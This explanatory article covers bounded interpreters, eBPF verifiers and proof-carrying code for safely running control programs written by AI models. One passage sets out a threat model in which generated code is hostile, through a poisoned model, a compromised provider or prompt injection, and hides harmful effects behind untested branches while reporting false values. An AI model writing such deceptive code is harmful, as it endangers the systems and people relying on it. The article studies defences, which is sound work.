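# Restricted instruction sets and bounded interpreters for running untrusted programs written by AI models

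## What a bounded interpreter is and what it is asked to run

A bounded interpreter is a program that executes another program step by step, within fixed limits on memory and on the number of steps. It accepts only a short list of operations, and the program it runs can reach the outside world only through the functions supplied to it. Engineers have run untrusted code this way since the early 1990s. That code now includes programs written by AI models, which act on the world and often run without anyone reading them first.

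A program of this sort is a control program, which means its output decides actions, such as motor commands, scheduling choices or tool calls. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes generated code used as robot policies, tool calls and reusable skills that an AI system stores.

### Programs that models write today

*Adaptive Code Generation for Controlling Robots* (Flerlage, Wittkopp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for controlling a four-legged robot, so far tested only in simulation. A user types a wish such as "Explore until you find a red object". A model turns it into a Python program that may call only a library of movement functions, and a purpose-built virtual machine runs it. When the sensors detect something new, the system gives the model a snapshot of the running program, including the current instruction and the values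 of its variables, so that a revised program can continue from there. Two of the three models tested succeeded about 82 per cent of the time and the third about 46 per cent, with only three attempts per task. The commands were mostly valid, and Flerlage and colleagues attribute the failures to errors such as wrong targets and stopping too early.

There is less room for error in a processor scheduler, the part of an operating system that picks which task runs next and on which processor core. Linux now lets administrators load their own schedulers as eBPF programs, small programs that run inside the kernel (the core of the operating system) once a tool has checked them. In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave the coding agent Claude Code an empty folder and asked for a basic first-in, first-out scheduler. One attempt in three worked, taking 33 minutes, 221 calls to the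 model and about $6. The agent needed full administrator rights and could crash the machine. *MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports better results. In its developers' own tests, the generated schedulers loaded and stayed stable across 120 configurations, after rounds of automatic repair but no human edits to the code. They beat the Linux default by 26.5 per cent on average on the main performance measure.

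For device drivers, which translate the kernel's requests into commands for a piece of hardware, the evidence is thinner and concerns the updating of old drivers. *Keeping Up with the Kernel* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's patches with developers' own in 316 cases where developers had amended a driver because an interface elsewhere in Linux had changed. The model, DeepSeek Flash, matched the human change in 41.0 per cent of cases where the old driver no longer compiled, but in only 3.3 per cent of cases where it still did. Some of the patches that differed were acceptable alternatives, but others had defects. Successful compilation is also weak evidence that a patch is correct. The paper cites an automatic rewriting rule from 2016 that left a memory error in four LED drivers for more than four years, and compiling the drivers could not expose it.

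The simplest control programs are scripts that chain tool calls. A tool is any function a model may use, such as a search or a database query. In the older arrangement, the model emits a structured request for each call, but it can now write one script that makes them all. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which the model is asked for the circumference of a circle and the area of a square, and writes a few lines of Python that call both functions and print both answers. On a 309-task benchmark, scripts matched or beat separate requests for 11 of 14 models. The gap appeared on tasks that needed many calls. With separate requests, Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop calls when a task needed about 70 at once, while its scripts still made all 100 in the largest test.

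Patel and colleagues ran these scripts in an ordinary shell process, which can do far more than call two functions. This was tolerable because their tools were dummies that only recorded their arguments. Commercial services can't rely on dummy tools, and Varda, Pai and Gupta point out in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* that code an agent writes on the fly has to run somewhere secure. Anthropic recommends code for loops, conditions and data handling in its *advanced tool use* announcement. According to its documentation, developers on its platform must mark each tool that generated code may call. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* runs generated code in a sandbox that has no file system and blocks outside network requests by default.

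### How the machine works

Take a made-up control program for a wheeled robot:

```
0  distance = call read_distance()
1  if distance < 50, go to 4
2  call set_speed(10)
3  go to 0
4  call set_speed(0)
5  halt
```

Each line of the program is an instruction, meaning one elementary operation. The instruction vocabulary is the list of operations a program may contain, and the machine rejects anything else. Here the vocabulary has four operations: call a function, jump conditionally, jump unconditionally, and halt.

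Bytecode is a program of this kind in compact numerical form, for another program to read. A compiler translates a whole program from one language into another before it runs. The standard Python compiler turns the robot programs of Flerlage and colleagues into bytecode. Other compilers produce machine code, which the processor executes directly. An interpreter reads the instructions one at a time and carries out each one itself, without translating the program first, so it can refuse any of them.

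*Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (Bochkov, 2026) describes the loop of a small machine for whole-number arithmetic. Before each instruction, the interpreter checks that the step count is below its limit and that the current position is inside the program. It then decodes the instruction and checks the number of arguments and any memory address or jump target it mentions. If every check passes, the interpreter executes the instruction and adds one to the step count. If a check fails, it records which rule the instruction would have broken and ends the run.

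A controlled stop of that kind is called a trap. Other systems call the step limit fuel, or gas on blockchains. It is a counter that goes down as the program runs, and the interpreter stops the program when the counter reaches zero. With 1,000 units of fuel and an empty room, the robot program above would run its four-instruction loop 250 times and then stop, possibly with the wheels still turning at the last speed it set.

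Bochkov's machine illustrates the design but does not test it against hostile code. In his experiments, the model only picks one of five arithmetic operations, and a fixed template supplies the rest of the program. The machine has no instructions for files, networks or the shell, but Bochkov says this does not amount to a security audit.

The functions in the robot example, `read_distance` and `set_speed`, are host functions, which the surrounding system supplies and the untrusted program may call. Setting the speed is an effect, meaning a change to anything outside the program's memory. A capability is an unforgeable permission to use one resource or host function. A program that holds a capability for the left motor cannot create one for the right motor, because no instruction creates capabilities.

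The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. In the example, it contains the interpreter, both host functions, and the operating system and hardware underneath. It does not contain the control program, because the purpose of the arrangement is to avoid having to trust that program.

### What may be wrong with the program

The program may be wrong by accident. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model told only to cut one application's delay can write a scheduler that starves background tasks of processor time, which may cause stalls across the system. Their remedy is to accept a scheduler only if background work also keeps a set share of its former speed, 85 per cent in one example. Zheng and colleagues likewise assume that the AI is potentially "non-cautious" and withhold administrator rights from it.

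Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, assume something worse, that the program is hostile. They describe three ways this could happen. An attacker may compromise the company that provides the model, an attacker may poison the model's training data, or the model may follow instructions in text it reads while working, such as a web page, which is known as prompt injection. They therefore treat the generated code as Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a component that may behave in any way. The code may hide a harmful effect behind a branch that no test reaches, and every value it reports may be false.

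Testing is a poor defence against such a program because a test only shows what the code did during that test. Running the program again does not help either if it has already done something irreversible. A database query that returned the wrong answer is easy to repeat, but if a bad driver's disk write destroyed the only copy of a file, replacing the driver with a better one does not recover the file.

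Assuming that a program is hostile takes little extra work at this level, because a check that stops a malicious program from writing outside its memory also stops a buggy one, and nobody has to work out which it is. The assumption may be overcautious, since Hu and colleagues do not measure how often models produce hostile code. Under it, nothing in the design may depend on the good faith of the program's author. Restrictions cannot make a hostile program useful, however, since it can always do nothing.

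### Four restrictions and the harm each one excludes

A small instruction set excludes operations that its designers never examined. If no instruction opens a file or starts a process, no combination of instructions can do so, unless the host provides a function for it.

Checked memory protects the surrounding system's data. The interpreter checks every address against the bounds of the program's own memory region and traps if the program tries to read or write outside them.

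A fuel counter stops programs that would otherwise run forever. The robot language of Flerlage and colleagues is Turing-complete, which means it can express any computation, including endless loops. No general method can determine in advance which programs in such a language will finish, but the counter works without that information.

Limiting a script to a list of capabilities prevents it from affecting anything its task does not need. For example, a script whose only capability is to read a sales table cannot email the table to a stranger.

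Even together, the four limits allow a wrong action that breaks none of them. Calling `set_speed(10)` in front of a wall uses a listed instruction, accesses no memory outside the program's own, uses one unit of fuel and calls a function the program is allowed to call. The scheduler that starves tasks fails in the same way. The eBPF verifier checks programs for memory safety and termination, so Zheng and colleagues had to add a separate analysis for starvation and unfairness.

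### Where the ideas come from

Packet filters are the nearest ancestor of bounded interpreters. A network monitor usually needs only a few of the packets that pass through a machine, and copying all of them out of the kernel is wasteful. The BSD packet filter of 1993 let the monitor give the kernel a small program, which an interpreter inside the kernel ran on each packet. In the same year, Robert Wahbe and colleagues published software fault isolation, which used ordinary machine code instead of an interpreter and inserted instructions that confined memory writes and jumps to an assigned region.

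Java, which appeared in 1995, brought bytecode checking into wide use. Before running downloaded bytecode, the receiving machine checked it for violations of the language's typing rules. In George Necula's proof-carrying code (1997), the sender does the harder work of proving the program safe and attaches the proof, which the receiver only has to check. *Keel* (2026) applies this idea to eBPF.

eBPF itself grew out of the packet filter and entered Linux in 2014. It lets developers run custom programs inside the kernel, where, as Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, summarise it, a verifier first proves each program safe. WebAssembly, which reached the major web browsers in 2017, is a bytecode that compilers usually turn into machine code with the safety checks built in.

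### Two questions that divide the approaches

These designs differ in where their guarantees come from. Hu and colleagues sort them by whether the check happens once, before the program runs, or at each action, and by whether it tests that an action is permitted or that it is correct. For example, if the kernel requests a write to block 100 and the disk driver writes to block 200, the action may be permitted but is still incorrect.

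| | Is the action permitted? | Is the action correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Checked before the program runs, and again for every new version | Fixed lists of allowed operations; the eBPF verifier | Proof-carrying code and other proofs supplied with the program; tests derived from a specification |
| Checked at each action, by code that stays the same when the program changes | Software fault isolation; filters on requests to the operating system; monitors that keep a driver from misusing its device | A mediator that compares each proposed action with the specification |

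The eBPF verifier at top left is a static verifier, a tool that analyses a program before it runs and rejects it unless it can establish that the program is safe. The right-hand column depends on refinement, a proved relation in which an implementation does only what its specification allows. Hu and colleagues would test for that relation one action at a time. Their mediator is trusted code that checks each proposed effect before performing it, and no other code can perform effects. A bounded interpreter with listed capabilities is at bottom left.

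The timing matters more when a model is the author, because models rewrite programs often and with little effort. A proof covers one version of one program, so each rewrite needs a new proof. A mediator keeps checking against the same specification, so a rewritten driver gains no new authority. But the mediator has to cover every path to the outside world, and a single piece of shared memory that it does not monitor voids the guarantee. Hu and colleagues concede that a system with proofs all the way down to a trusted model of the machine would need no mediator, but they doubt that anyone can build such a system for constantly regenerated machine code on real hardware.

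They also advocate the bottom-right cell, but theirs is a position paper with no implementation or measurements. The table lays out the options reasonably well but doesn't rank them. The right-hand column also requires a written specification of what counts as correct, and a mediator will enforce a mistake in that specification as strictly as the rest.

Working systems often fit more than one of these categories. Linux checks a custom scheduler with the eBPF verifier before loading it and, as Zhang and colleagues describe, removes it at run time if tasks stall.

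## Checking every instruction while the program runs

The main advantage of a small interpreter is that one proof about it covers every program it runs. The proof depends only on the instructions and the checks around them, so it holds no matter who wrote the program or how often a model rewrites it.

The proof is short enough to give in full for a toy machine. The one below controls a heater.

### A machine with nine instructions

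The machine has four registers, r0 to r3, each holding one whole number, and a memory of 16 words, addressed 0 to 15. Every run starts with 20 units of fuel. The host supplies two functions: `read_temperature` puts the room temperature into a register, and `set_heater` sets the heater's power as a percentage.

| Instruction | What it does | What the interpreter checks first |
|---|---|---|
| `CONST r, n` | Puts the number n into register r | r exists |
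| `LOAD r, s` | Copies a word from memory into r; s holds the address | Both registers exist; the address is between 0 and 15 |
| `STORE r, s` | Copies r into memory; s holds the address | Both registers exist; the address is between 0 and 15 |
| `SUB r, s, t` | Puts s minus t into r | All three registers exist |
| `MUL r, s, t` | Puts s times t into r | All three registers exist |
| `JLT r, s, n` | Jumps to line n if r is less than s | Both registers and line n exist |
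| `JMP n` | Jumps to line n | Line n exists |
| `CALL f, r` | Calls host function f, with r for its argument or result | f is on the list; r exists |
| `HALT` | Ends the run | Nothing |

`LOAD` and `STORE` take their address from a register, whose value may depend on an earlier reading from the thermometer. The interpreter therefore checks the address each time it reaches either instruction.

It repeats the following steps until the program halts or traps:

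1. Test the fuel. If it is zero, trap.
2. Test the program counter, which is the number of the line to execute next. If there is no such line, trap.
3. Decode the line, which means working out which of the nine instructions it contains. If it contains none of them, trap.
4. Check the operands, meaning the registers, addresses, line numbers and function names that the instruction uses. If any check in the table fails, trap.
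5. Execute the instruction and set the program counter to the next line or the jump target.
6. Subtract one from the fuel.

All the checks come before step 5, so an instruction that fails one of them changes nothing.

### The heater program

The program below has a target of 21 degrees and runs the heater at 10 per cent of its power for each degree the room is below the target. The room is at 18 degrees.

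| Line | Instruction | Result | Fuel left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `CALL read_temperature, r0` | r0 = 18 | 19 |
| 1 | `CONST r1, 21` | r1 = 21 | 18 |
| 2 | `SUB r1, r1, r0` | r1 = 3 | 17 |
| 3 | `CONST r2, 10` | r2 = 10 | 16 |
| 4 | `MUL r1, r1, r2` | r1 = 30 | 15 |
| 5 | `CALL set_heater, r1` | Heater at 30 per cent | 14 |
| 6 | `HALT` | The run ends | 13 |

Now suppose the model makes an off-by-one error, one of the most common mistakes in programming, and writes `CONST r1, 16` followed by `LOAD r0, r1`. The `CONST` is harmless because 16 is a valid value. The `LOAD` then tries to read word 16 of a memory whose last word has address 15, so the interpreter traps at step 4.

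If line 0 of a program is `JMP 0`, that instruction jumps to itself. Each jump is legal, so the interpreter executes it 20 times, and the fuel test stops the run on the next pass. The instruction `CALL unlock_door, r0` traps immediately because `unlock_door` is not on the list of allowed calls, whether or not the building has an electronic lock.

Because none of its checks concerns temperature, the interpreter does not stop a program that heats an already hot room. If two operands in line 2 are swapped, so that it reads `SUB r1, r0, r1`, and the room is at 30 degrees, the program computes (30 − 21) × 10 and sets the heater to 90 per cent. It halts after seven steps with 13 units of fuel left, just as the correct version did.

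The correct program also has a problem in that room, because it computes −90 and passes it to `set_heater`. The result depends on how `set_heater` was written, since that function is part of the trusted base and has to do its own checking.

### A published machine of this kind

Bochkov's integer machine has the same design on a larger scale, with 16 registers, 256 memory cells and a limit of 1,024 steps. A program may contain up to 256 instructions and print up to 4,096 characters.

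The machine is deterministic, so the same program always produces the same run. This requires a full definition of the arithmetic. For example, a result too large for 64 bits wraps around, and division rounds towards zero. Bochkov uses this determinism for replay. The machine stores a checksum of the program and another of the result, which includes a record of every instruction executed, so anyone can run the program again and compare the checksums. They don't cover the machine's settings, which the user has to keep separately. Replaying the heater program would also require a record of the temperatures, the only thing in its run that can vary.

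Bochkov supplies a specification and self-tests for the machine, but he does not prove that it is safe. The mathematical results in his paper concern the neural network that receives the machine's answers. The self-tests cover several areas, including basic arithmetic, a loop that computes factorials, division by zero, memory access and the step limit. He also points out that limits on instructions do not limit the size of the program file, so a host that accepts files from strangers needs a separate size limit.

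### One proof for all programs

To state the safety theorem for the heater machine, add to its state a log of every memory access and every host call so far. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at every moment of a run. It has three parts:

- Every memory access in the log is to an address from 0 to 15.
- The fuel is zero or more.
- Every call in the log is to `read_temperature` or `set_heater`.

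The theorem is that the invariant holds throughout every run of every program, whatever the thermometer returns, and that every run ends after at most 20 instructions.

Write Inv(s) for "the invariant holds in state s", and s → s' for "one pass of the loop turns state s into state s'". The proof needs two facts:

```
Inv(s0)                                 it holds at the start
if Inv(s) and s → s', then Inv(s')      each pass preserves it
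```

At the start the log is empty and the fuel is 20, so Inv(s0) is true. To show that each pass preserves the invariant, suppose it holds and consider what one pass can do. If a check fails, the machine traps, the log stays as it was and so does the fuel. If every check succeeds, the fuel was at least 1, because step 1 tested it, and so it is at least 0 after the subtraction. That leaves the log, with one case for each instruction:

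- `CONST`, `SUB`, `MUL`, `JLT`, `JMP` and `HALT` add nothing to the log.
- `LOAD` and `STORE` each add one address, which step 4 has just found to be between 0 and 15.
- `CALL` adds one function, which step 4 has just found on the list.

The invariant therefore holds in s0 and, by induction, in every later state of the run. Termination is easier to prove. The fuel starts at 20, falls by one with each instruction and never goes below zero, so a run executes at most 20 instructions. This assumes that the host functions return. If `read_temperature` waits forever for a broken sensor, the interpreter also waits forever.

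The proof covers instructions one at a time rather than whole programs. Its nine cases, one for each operation, are enough for all 4,782,969 ways to fill seven lines with operation names, not counting the choice of registers and numbers, and testing has no comparable shortcut.

The best argument for a small vocabulary is that each extra instruction adds a case to the proof and some code to the interpreter, and either may contain a mistake. For example, a division instruction needs a check for zero, and a bit-shift instruction needs a limit on the size of the shift. Some instructions would make the theorem false, such as one that let the program add functions to the host's list.

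A small instruction set also makes programs longer. The heater machine has no `ADD` instruction, so a program has to compute a + b by putting 0 in a register, subtracting b from it and subtracting the result from a. That takes three instructions and three units of fuel, where an `ADD` would take one of each.

A reader can check nine cases by eye, but real instruction sets are much larger. Interpreters inside operating-system kernels have had trouble with out-of-bounds memory accesses, illegal jumps, arithmetic errors and infinite loops, all of which the checks are meant to catch. For instruction sets of this size, researchers use a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. Two of the best known are Isabelle and Coq, now called Rocq.

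### Fuel as a proof device

Coq accepts only total functions, which are functions that return a result for every input. An ordinary interpreter is not total, because it never returns if the input is `JMP 0`. Adding a fuel argument solves the problem:

```
run(0, s)     = out of fuel
run(n + 1, s) = s                   if s has halted or trapped
run(n + 1, s) = run(n, step(s))     otherwise
```

Here n is the remaining fuel and `step` makes one pass through the loop. Each recursive call to `run` has one less unit of fuel, so the calculation must end no matter what the program does. This makes the interpreter an ordinary mathematical function, and researchers can prove properties of it by induction on n.

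A theorem that holds for every fuel limit n covers runs of every finite length, so memory safety does not depend on the limit an engineer later picks. But fuel counts instructions, not seconds, so a host call that takes a minute uses no more fuel than a subtraction.

### CertrBPF

CertrBPF (2022) carries out this argument for an instruction set in practical use. It is an interpreter for microcontrollers, the small chips found in sensors and appliances, that runs under the RIOT operating system. Many of these chips have no hardware to keep one program out of another's memory, and they are too small to hold the tool Linux uses to check eBPF programs in advance. RIOT therefore has its own small version of eBPF, called rBPF, whose interpreter checks memory accesses as they happen. *Femto-Containers* (2022), which describes the RIOT system, puts the interpreter and a simple preliminary checker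 at about 500 lines of C and gives this small size as a reason for attempting a full proof.

CertrBPF's invariant resembles the heater machine's. It requires that each of the eleven registers holds a 64-bit whole number, that the program's memory regions are valid and do not overlap, and that every jump lands inside the program. CertrBPF's developers proved in Coq that the interpreter preserves the invariant and that no state satisfying it leads to a crash. Before each memory access, the interpreter searches the program's regions for one that contains all the requested bytes and permits the operation, and it stops the program if it finds none.

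The interpreter does not check values that are fixed in the program's text, such as register numbers and jump targets, because the preliminary checker has already tested them. The interpreter's safety proof assumes that the checker has run, and the developers also proved the checker correct.

All this concerns a model written in Coq's own language, while the chip runs a program compiled from C. To connect the two, the developers rewrote the model in a style close to C and proved that the new version computes the same function. A tool then translated this version into C. They did not trust the tool, so they loaded its output back into Coq and proved that the C code does what the model does.

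Most of the work went into connecting the models to the C code. The models and proofs come to about 36,000 lines of Coq. The isolation proof takes up about 4,800 of them, and about 23,500 make the connection to the C code, without which the theorem would apply only to the models.

Even so, the proof relies on the definition of C used by CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof. For the tests reported in *Making an eBPF Virtual Machine Faster on Microcontrollers*, however, Yuan, Lion and colleagues compiled the code with GCC, which has no such proof. They chose settings that bring GCC's treatment of C closer to CompCert's, which is a sensible precaution but does not prove that the compiled code is correct. The developers also have to trust their own definition of what each instruction should do, because an error there would pass through every later stage.

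The proof did not make the interpreter slow. In the developers' first measurements, on three types of chip, CertrBPF averaged sensor readings faster than the unverified interpreter, although branch instructions were much slower on one chip. It also took up less storage, and Yuan and colleagues later found the same, measuring 1,502 bytes against 2,018. The first comparison slightly favored CertrBPF, because the version tested had no code for calling RIOT's functions. Without that code, it could not have run the heater program.

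Yuan and colleagues then made the memory check faster. The original check searches the list of regions from the beginning each time. The new one records which region each instruction used last and checks that region first, which saves time in loops. They proved that the faster interpreter returns the same result as the original for every program, and it sped up most of their benchmarks. Copying a single item became slower, because the program spent time recording the region but ended before the record could be used.

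That improvement also shows a drawback of the approach, since any change to the interpreter requires new proofs. Adding one field to the machine's state would have forced the team to redo proofs about functions that never touch the field, and much of their paper explains how they avoided this. In 2024 some of the same researchers added a compiler that turns parts of a program into machine code, and they proved the compiler correct too.

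### WasmRef-Isabelle

WasmRef-Isabelle is a WebAssembly interpreter whose developers proved that it follows a formal version of the WebAssembly specification written for Isabelle. The proof covers more than isolation, because the interpreter must produce the right answers as well as stay within its memory.

In 2018, *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* presented a version of the specification that the proof assistant Isabelle could check, a verified interpreter, and a proof that the language's type system is sound. The proof exposed several problems in the official specification, which the WebAssembly working group took into account. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2026) also found previously unknown bugs in the Linux implementation of eBPF while writing a formal definition of its instructions for *Formalizing the Linux eBPF Core ISA*. Their fixes are now in the kernel.

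An interpreter that stays close to a specification tends to be slow. WebAssembly's official reference interpreter was so slow that the developers of Wasmtime, a widely used WebAssembly engine, gave up testing against it. The interpreter's maintainers chose not to speed it up, because they wanted the code to match the text of the standard.

WasmRef-Isabelle deals with this through two refinement proofs. The first links the specification to a simple interpreter that stores memory as a list, so reaching a distant word means going through every word before it. The second links the simple interpreter to a faster one that uses ordinary arrays, where reaching any word takes the same time. In a conference talk, Trela, one of the developers, reported that WasmRef-Isabelle completed 2,740,908 tests, each in under a second, while the reference interpreter completed 1,900,091, the slowest of which took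 48 seconds.

These tests are a form of fuzzing, in which a tool generates large numbers of programs and runs each one on two implementations. If the answers differ, at least one implementation is wrong. Wasmtime's developers adopted WasmRef-Isabelle as the standard of comparison for their engine, which compiles programs to machine code. In that role, the verified interpreter only helps find errors in the faster engine, which runs the untrusted programs in production. Fuzzing covers only the programs that the tool generates.

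The proof also leaves out part of the code that runs. Conrad Watt (2022) first proposed using a verified interpreter this way in *wasmtime / PR #3797 Agenda item 03-17*, where he described a modified copy of the reference interpreter with a verified core that Isabelle had generated from his formal specification. The code around the core was not verified. Anyone relying on the interpreter's answers also has to trust Isabelle's code generator and the compiler that processes its output.

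### From Rocq to Metal

The developers of the next system instead prove the program correct and trust the interpreter. In *From Rocq to Metal*, Bergeron and Gorna (2026) focus on firmware, a device's built-in software, particularly in hardware wallets, which store the keys to digital money. They argue that generated code increases the amount of firmware people must review, and that reviewers could read a short theorem about each program instead of its code.

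They write each application as a single function:

```
step : State × Event → State × list of Effects
```

The function takes the current state and an event, such as a message or a button press, and returns a new state and a list of effects for the device to perform. It performs no effects itself. An unverified layer of ordinary code collects the events and carries out the effects.

This form allows proofs of properties that the heater theorem cannot express. For a heater, the event would be a temperature and the effect a power setting, and the theorem could be that `step` never sets the power above zero at 21 degrees or higher. That proof would fail for the program with the swapped operands. Bergeron and Gorna proved such properties for eight small programs. For example, their PIN program restores a user's remaining attempts only after a successful check, and their update program never goes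 back to an older version. Each proof took between 35 and 313 lines, for programs of 105 to 243 lines including their specifications. But the author of each program has to supply its proof.

Neither the interpreter, called Encore!, nor the compiler that produces its bytecode has been proved correct. Bergeron and Gorna state the compiler's correctness as a conjecture. The interpreter traps on some errors, such as a call to an address outside the code, but it does not check that values have the right type and relies on the compiler never to produce code that misuses them. The published description of the machine also has no fuel counter. Encore! is therefore unsuitable for untrusted bytecode, and Bergeron and Gorna do not present it as a sandbox. They hope to translate the interpreter's source code into Rocq and prove it correct there, which would supply one of the two missing proofs.

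### How much slower interpretation is

CertrBPF's developers compared it only with another interpreter, so their figures do not show the overhead of interpretation itself. Bergeron and Gorna measured that overhead by writing each of their eight programs a second time in Rust, a language that compiles to machine code, and counting the instructions that the processor executed for each version. For six of the programs, Encore! needed between 155 and 589 times as many instructions as Rust. A program that manipulates a tree of records needed only 34 times as many, because the Rust version also does most of its work on the tree. The highest ratio was 1,849, for a checksum that consists of a tight loop of bit operations. They included the checksum because they expected it to suit an interpreter badly.

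Most of this difference comes from the proof-friendly source code, which creates many small objects and never changes a value in place, rather than from interpretation. Bergeron and Gorna also compiled seven of the proved programs from the same source code to machine code with a tool called CertiRocq, and the compiled versions still needed 4 to 68 times as many instructions as the Rust ones. On the largest inputs that both could handle, Encore! needed 4.8 to 10 times as many instructions as the compiled versions. Interpretation itself thus multiplies the instruction count by an estimated five to ten. This estimate is rough because the two systems also manage memory differently.

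Encore! did better on memory, completing all 31 test cases within the 50 KiB available on the target chip, while the CertiRocq versions ran out of space in 10 of their 27. The interpreter adds 21 to 23 KiB of code to the device. In *Using eBPF for Microcontroller Compartmentalization*, Kubica gives both extra code and lost speed as reasons to replace an interpreter on such chips with a compiler.

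These instruction counts come from an emulator, and Bergeron and Gorna have not yet measured times on a real chip. Their program that decides whether a wallet may sign a request took 15,335 instructions in Rust and about 9 million in Encore!, which would take roughly 90 milliseconds on a chip that executes 100 million instructions a second. Someone approving a payment would hardly notice that delay, and a heater could tolerate a far longer one. It would be too slow for a motor controller that must respond a thousand times a second, because each response has to finish within one millisecond.

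## Checking the program before it runs

Once a static verifier has approved a program, the program can run as machine code without an interpreter, as eBPF programs do on Linux. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *VEP*, timed the Linux verifier on ten of the kernel's own sample programs and measured an average of 0.94 milliseconds. In a motor controller that responds a thousand times a second, a check that long would take up nearly all the time available for each response, but it only has to happen once, before the program starts.

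The verifier also rejects a bad program before it runs, so there is nothing to undo. An interpreter stops the program partway through, when the robot's wheels may already be turning or the disk driver may have written half a record.

The verifier has to decide in advance about every possible input, and no method can do this correctly for all programs. Its designers therefore allow it to reject some valid programs but never to accept a dangerous one, a rule given in *AI Assisted Formal Verification of the DPDK eBPF Verifier* (2026), a presentation about an eBPF verifier for network software. An accepted program uses only the memory that the host gave it, never reads a value before it has been written, and always finishes within a limited number of instructions.

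### How the Linux verifier works

The verifier goes through the program one instruction at a time, without any real inputs. For each register, it tracks the lowest and highest values the register might hold at that point, and marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown.

Suppose a program takes a byte from a network packet, calls it i, and uses it as an address in a memory of 16 words, like that of the heater machine:

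| Instruction | Range of i | Last eight bits of i |
|---|---|---|
| Read a byte into i | 0 to 255 | `????????` |
| Keep only the last four bits of i | 0 to 15 | `0000????` |
| Read word i of the memory | 0 to 15, so every possible address is valid | `0000????` |

The heater machine's interpreter would check the address each time it reached the third instruction. The verifier has shown that this check can never fail, so the program runs without the check. If the second instruction were missing, i could be as high as 255 and the verifier would reject the program, even if every packet that arrived contained a small number.

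Neither the range nor the known bits are enough alone. If a program clears every bit of i except the third and fourth from the end, i must be 0, 4, 8 or 12. The known bits express this exactly, but the range only shows that i lies between 0 and 12. If the program instead checks only that i < 10, the range becomes 0 to 9, but the known bits can't rule out 10 to 15. The verifier therefore uses each to make the other more precise, as *Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* describes.

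At a conditional jump, the verifier follows both paths, narrowing the range to the values that pass the test on one and to those that fail it on the other. Each further branch can double the number of paths. To limit this, the verifier abandons a path when an earlier one already covered the same situation. It also stops after processing a million instructions. Instructions in a loop count again on each repetition, so a long loop over a large table can exceed the limit even if it is harmless.

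The method is safe only if the description of a register includes every value the register could hold. The verifier has had errors that left some values out. A tool called Agni looks for these errors by translating the relevant C code into logical formulas and testing whether each operation covers all possible results. Its developers used it on 16 versions of the kernel, and it now runs as part of the verifier's automatic tests.

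### A safe program that the verifier rejects

*Keel* gives an example of what the ranges miss. A program records two stack traces, which are lists of the function calls in progress, one after the other in an 800-byte buffer. The first trace takes up some number of bytes, `usize`, between 0 and 800. The second starts where the first ends and may fill whatever space is left, which is 800 − `usize` bytes. The furthest byte it can reach is therefore always the same:

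```
usize + (800 − usize) = 800
```

The verifier has one range for the starting point and another for the length. Each is [0, 800], and it adds them:

```
[0, 800] + [0, 800] = [0, 1600]
```

The checker rejects the program because byte 1600 is outside the buffer. The second trace could reach that byte only if it started at 800 and was 800 bytes long, but a trace that starts at 800 has no space left. The checker cannot rule this case out because it stores the start and length as separate ranges, which cannot record that one goes down as the other goes up.

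A verifier can track such relations between registers, but this takes more time and more code. PREVAIL, an alternative eBPF verifier that runs outside the kernel, tracks them. In tests by Wu and colleagues, it accepted 19 of 31 safe programs, while the verifier in Linux 5.15 accepted 18. The sample is small, and ten of the programs came from PREVAIL's own test suite, but the results do not suggest that tracking relations prevents most rejections of safe programs.

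### Sending a proof with the program

The kernel currently has to both find and check the argument that a program is safe. Fink (2026) notes in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* that the kernel works under strict limits on time and memory. With proof-carrying code, the kernel only has to check the argument, which mostly means going through a list of steps.

In Necula's original design, the proof covered the whole program. Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021), in *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers*, proposed the same for eBPF, but the proofs turned out to be very large and the project ended. Newer systems ask for less. They leave the ordinary verifier in place and use a proof only where it gets stuck:

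1. The verifier reaches an instruction that it cannot approve.
2. It goes back over the instructions that affected the registers involved and writes down exact formulas for their values, where before it had only ranges.
3. It states a condition, P ∧ ¬C. P means "the program takes this path" and C means "the access is safe", so the whole condition is "the program takes this path and the access is unsafe".
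4. A solver outside the kernel tries to prove that no input meets the condition. If it succeeds, it supplies the proof as a certificate.
5. A checker inside the kernel tests the certificate. If the certificate is valid, the verifier carries on with the better information, and otherwise it rejects the program.

For the stack traces, with x standing for `usize`, the condition is:

```
P:        0 ≤ x ≤ 800
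C:        x + (800 − x) ≤ 800
P ∧ ¬C:   0 ≤ x ≤ 800   and   x + (800 − x) > 800
```

The certificate has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Twenty of the steps deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The rest amount to this:

```
1   x + (800 − x) = 800                        by arithmetic
2   x + (800 − x) > 800 only if 800 > 800      from 1
3   800 > 800 is false                         by arithmetic
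4   x + (800 − x) > 800                        assumed, from the condition
5   contradiction                              from 2, 3 and 4
```

Each step in a real certificate names one of 50 rules and the earlier steps it relies on. The checker applies each rule and records the conclusion. It accepts the certificate only if every rule fits and the last conclusion is a contradiction.

The kernel does not have to trust the solver. If a bug in the solver produces a bad proof, a correct checker rejects it, and the worst result is that a safe program does not load. This matters because solvers are much larger than the checker. Sun (2025), in *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, puts solvers at more than 500,000 lines of code and his checker at about 5,000.

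### How many more programs load

Sun's system, the eBPF Certificate Framework, follows the five steps above, and the kernel pauses its analysis while the solver runs. Sun proposed it to the Linux developers in November 2025. In his tests, it admitted 403 (79 per cent) of 512 programs that the verifier had rejected.

One of Sun's examples needs a proof that a path can never occur. The program computes a number that can only be 0 or −134. If the number is negative, the program then tests whether it equals −136. If it does, the program reads a register that nothing has written to. That branch is impossible, but the range and known bits that the verifier tracks for the number both allow −136, so it rejects the program. The certificate proving this simple fact takes 715 steps and 17,244 bytes. The largest certificate in Sun's tests was 8.4 megabytes, and the checker took up to about three seconds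 on the largest ones.

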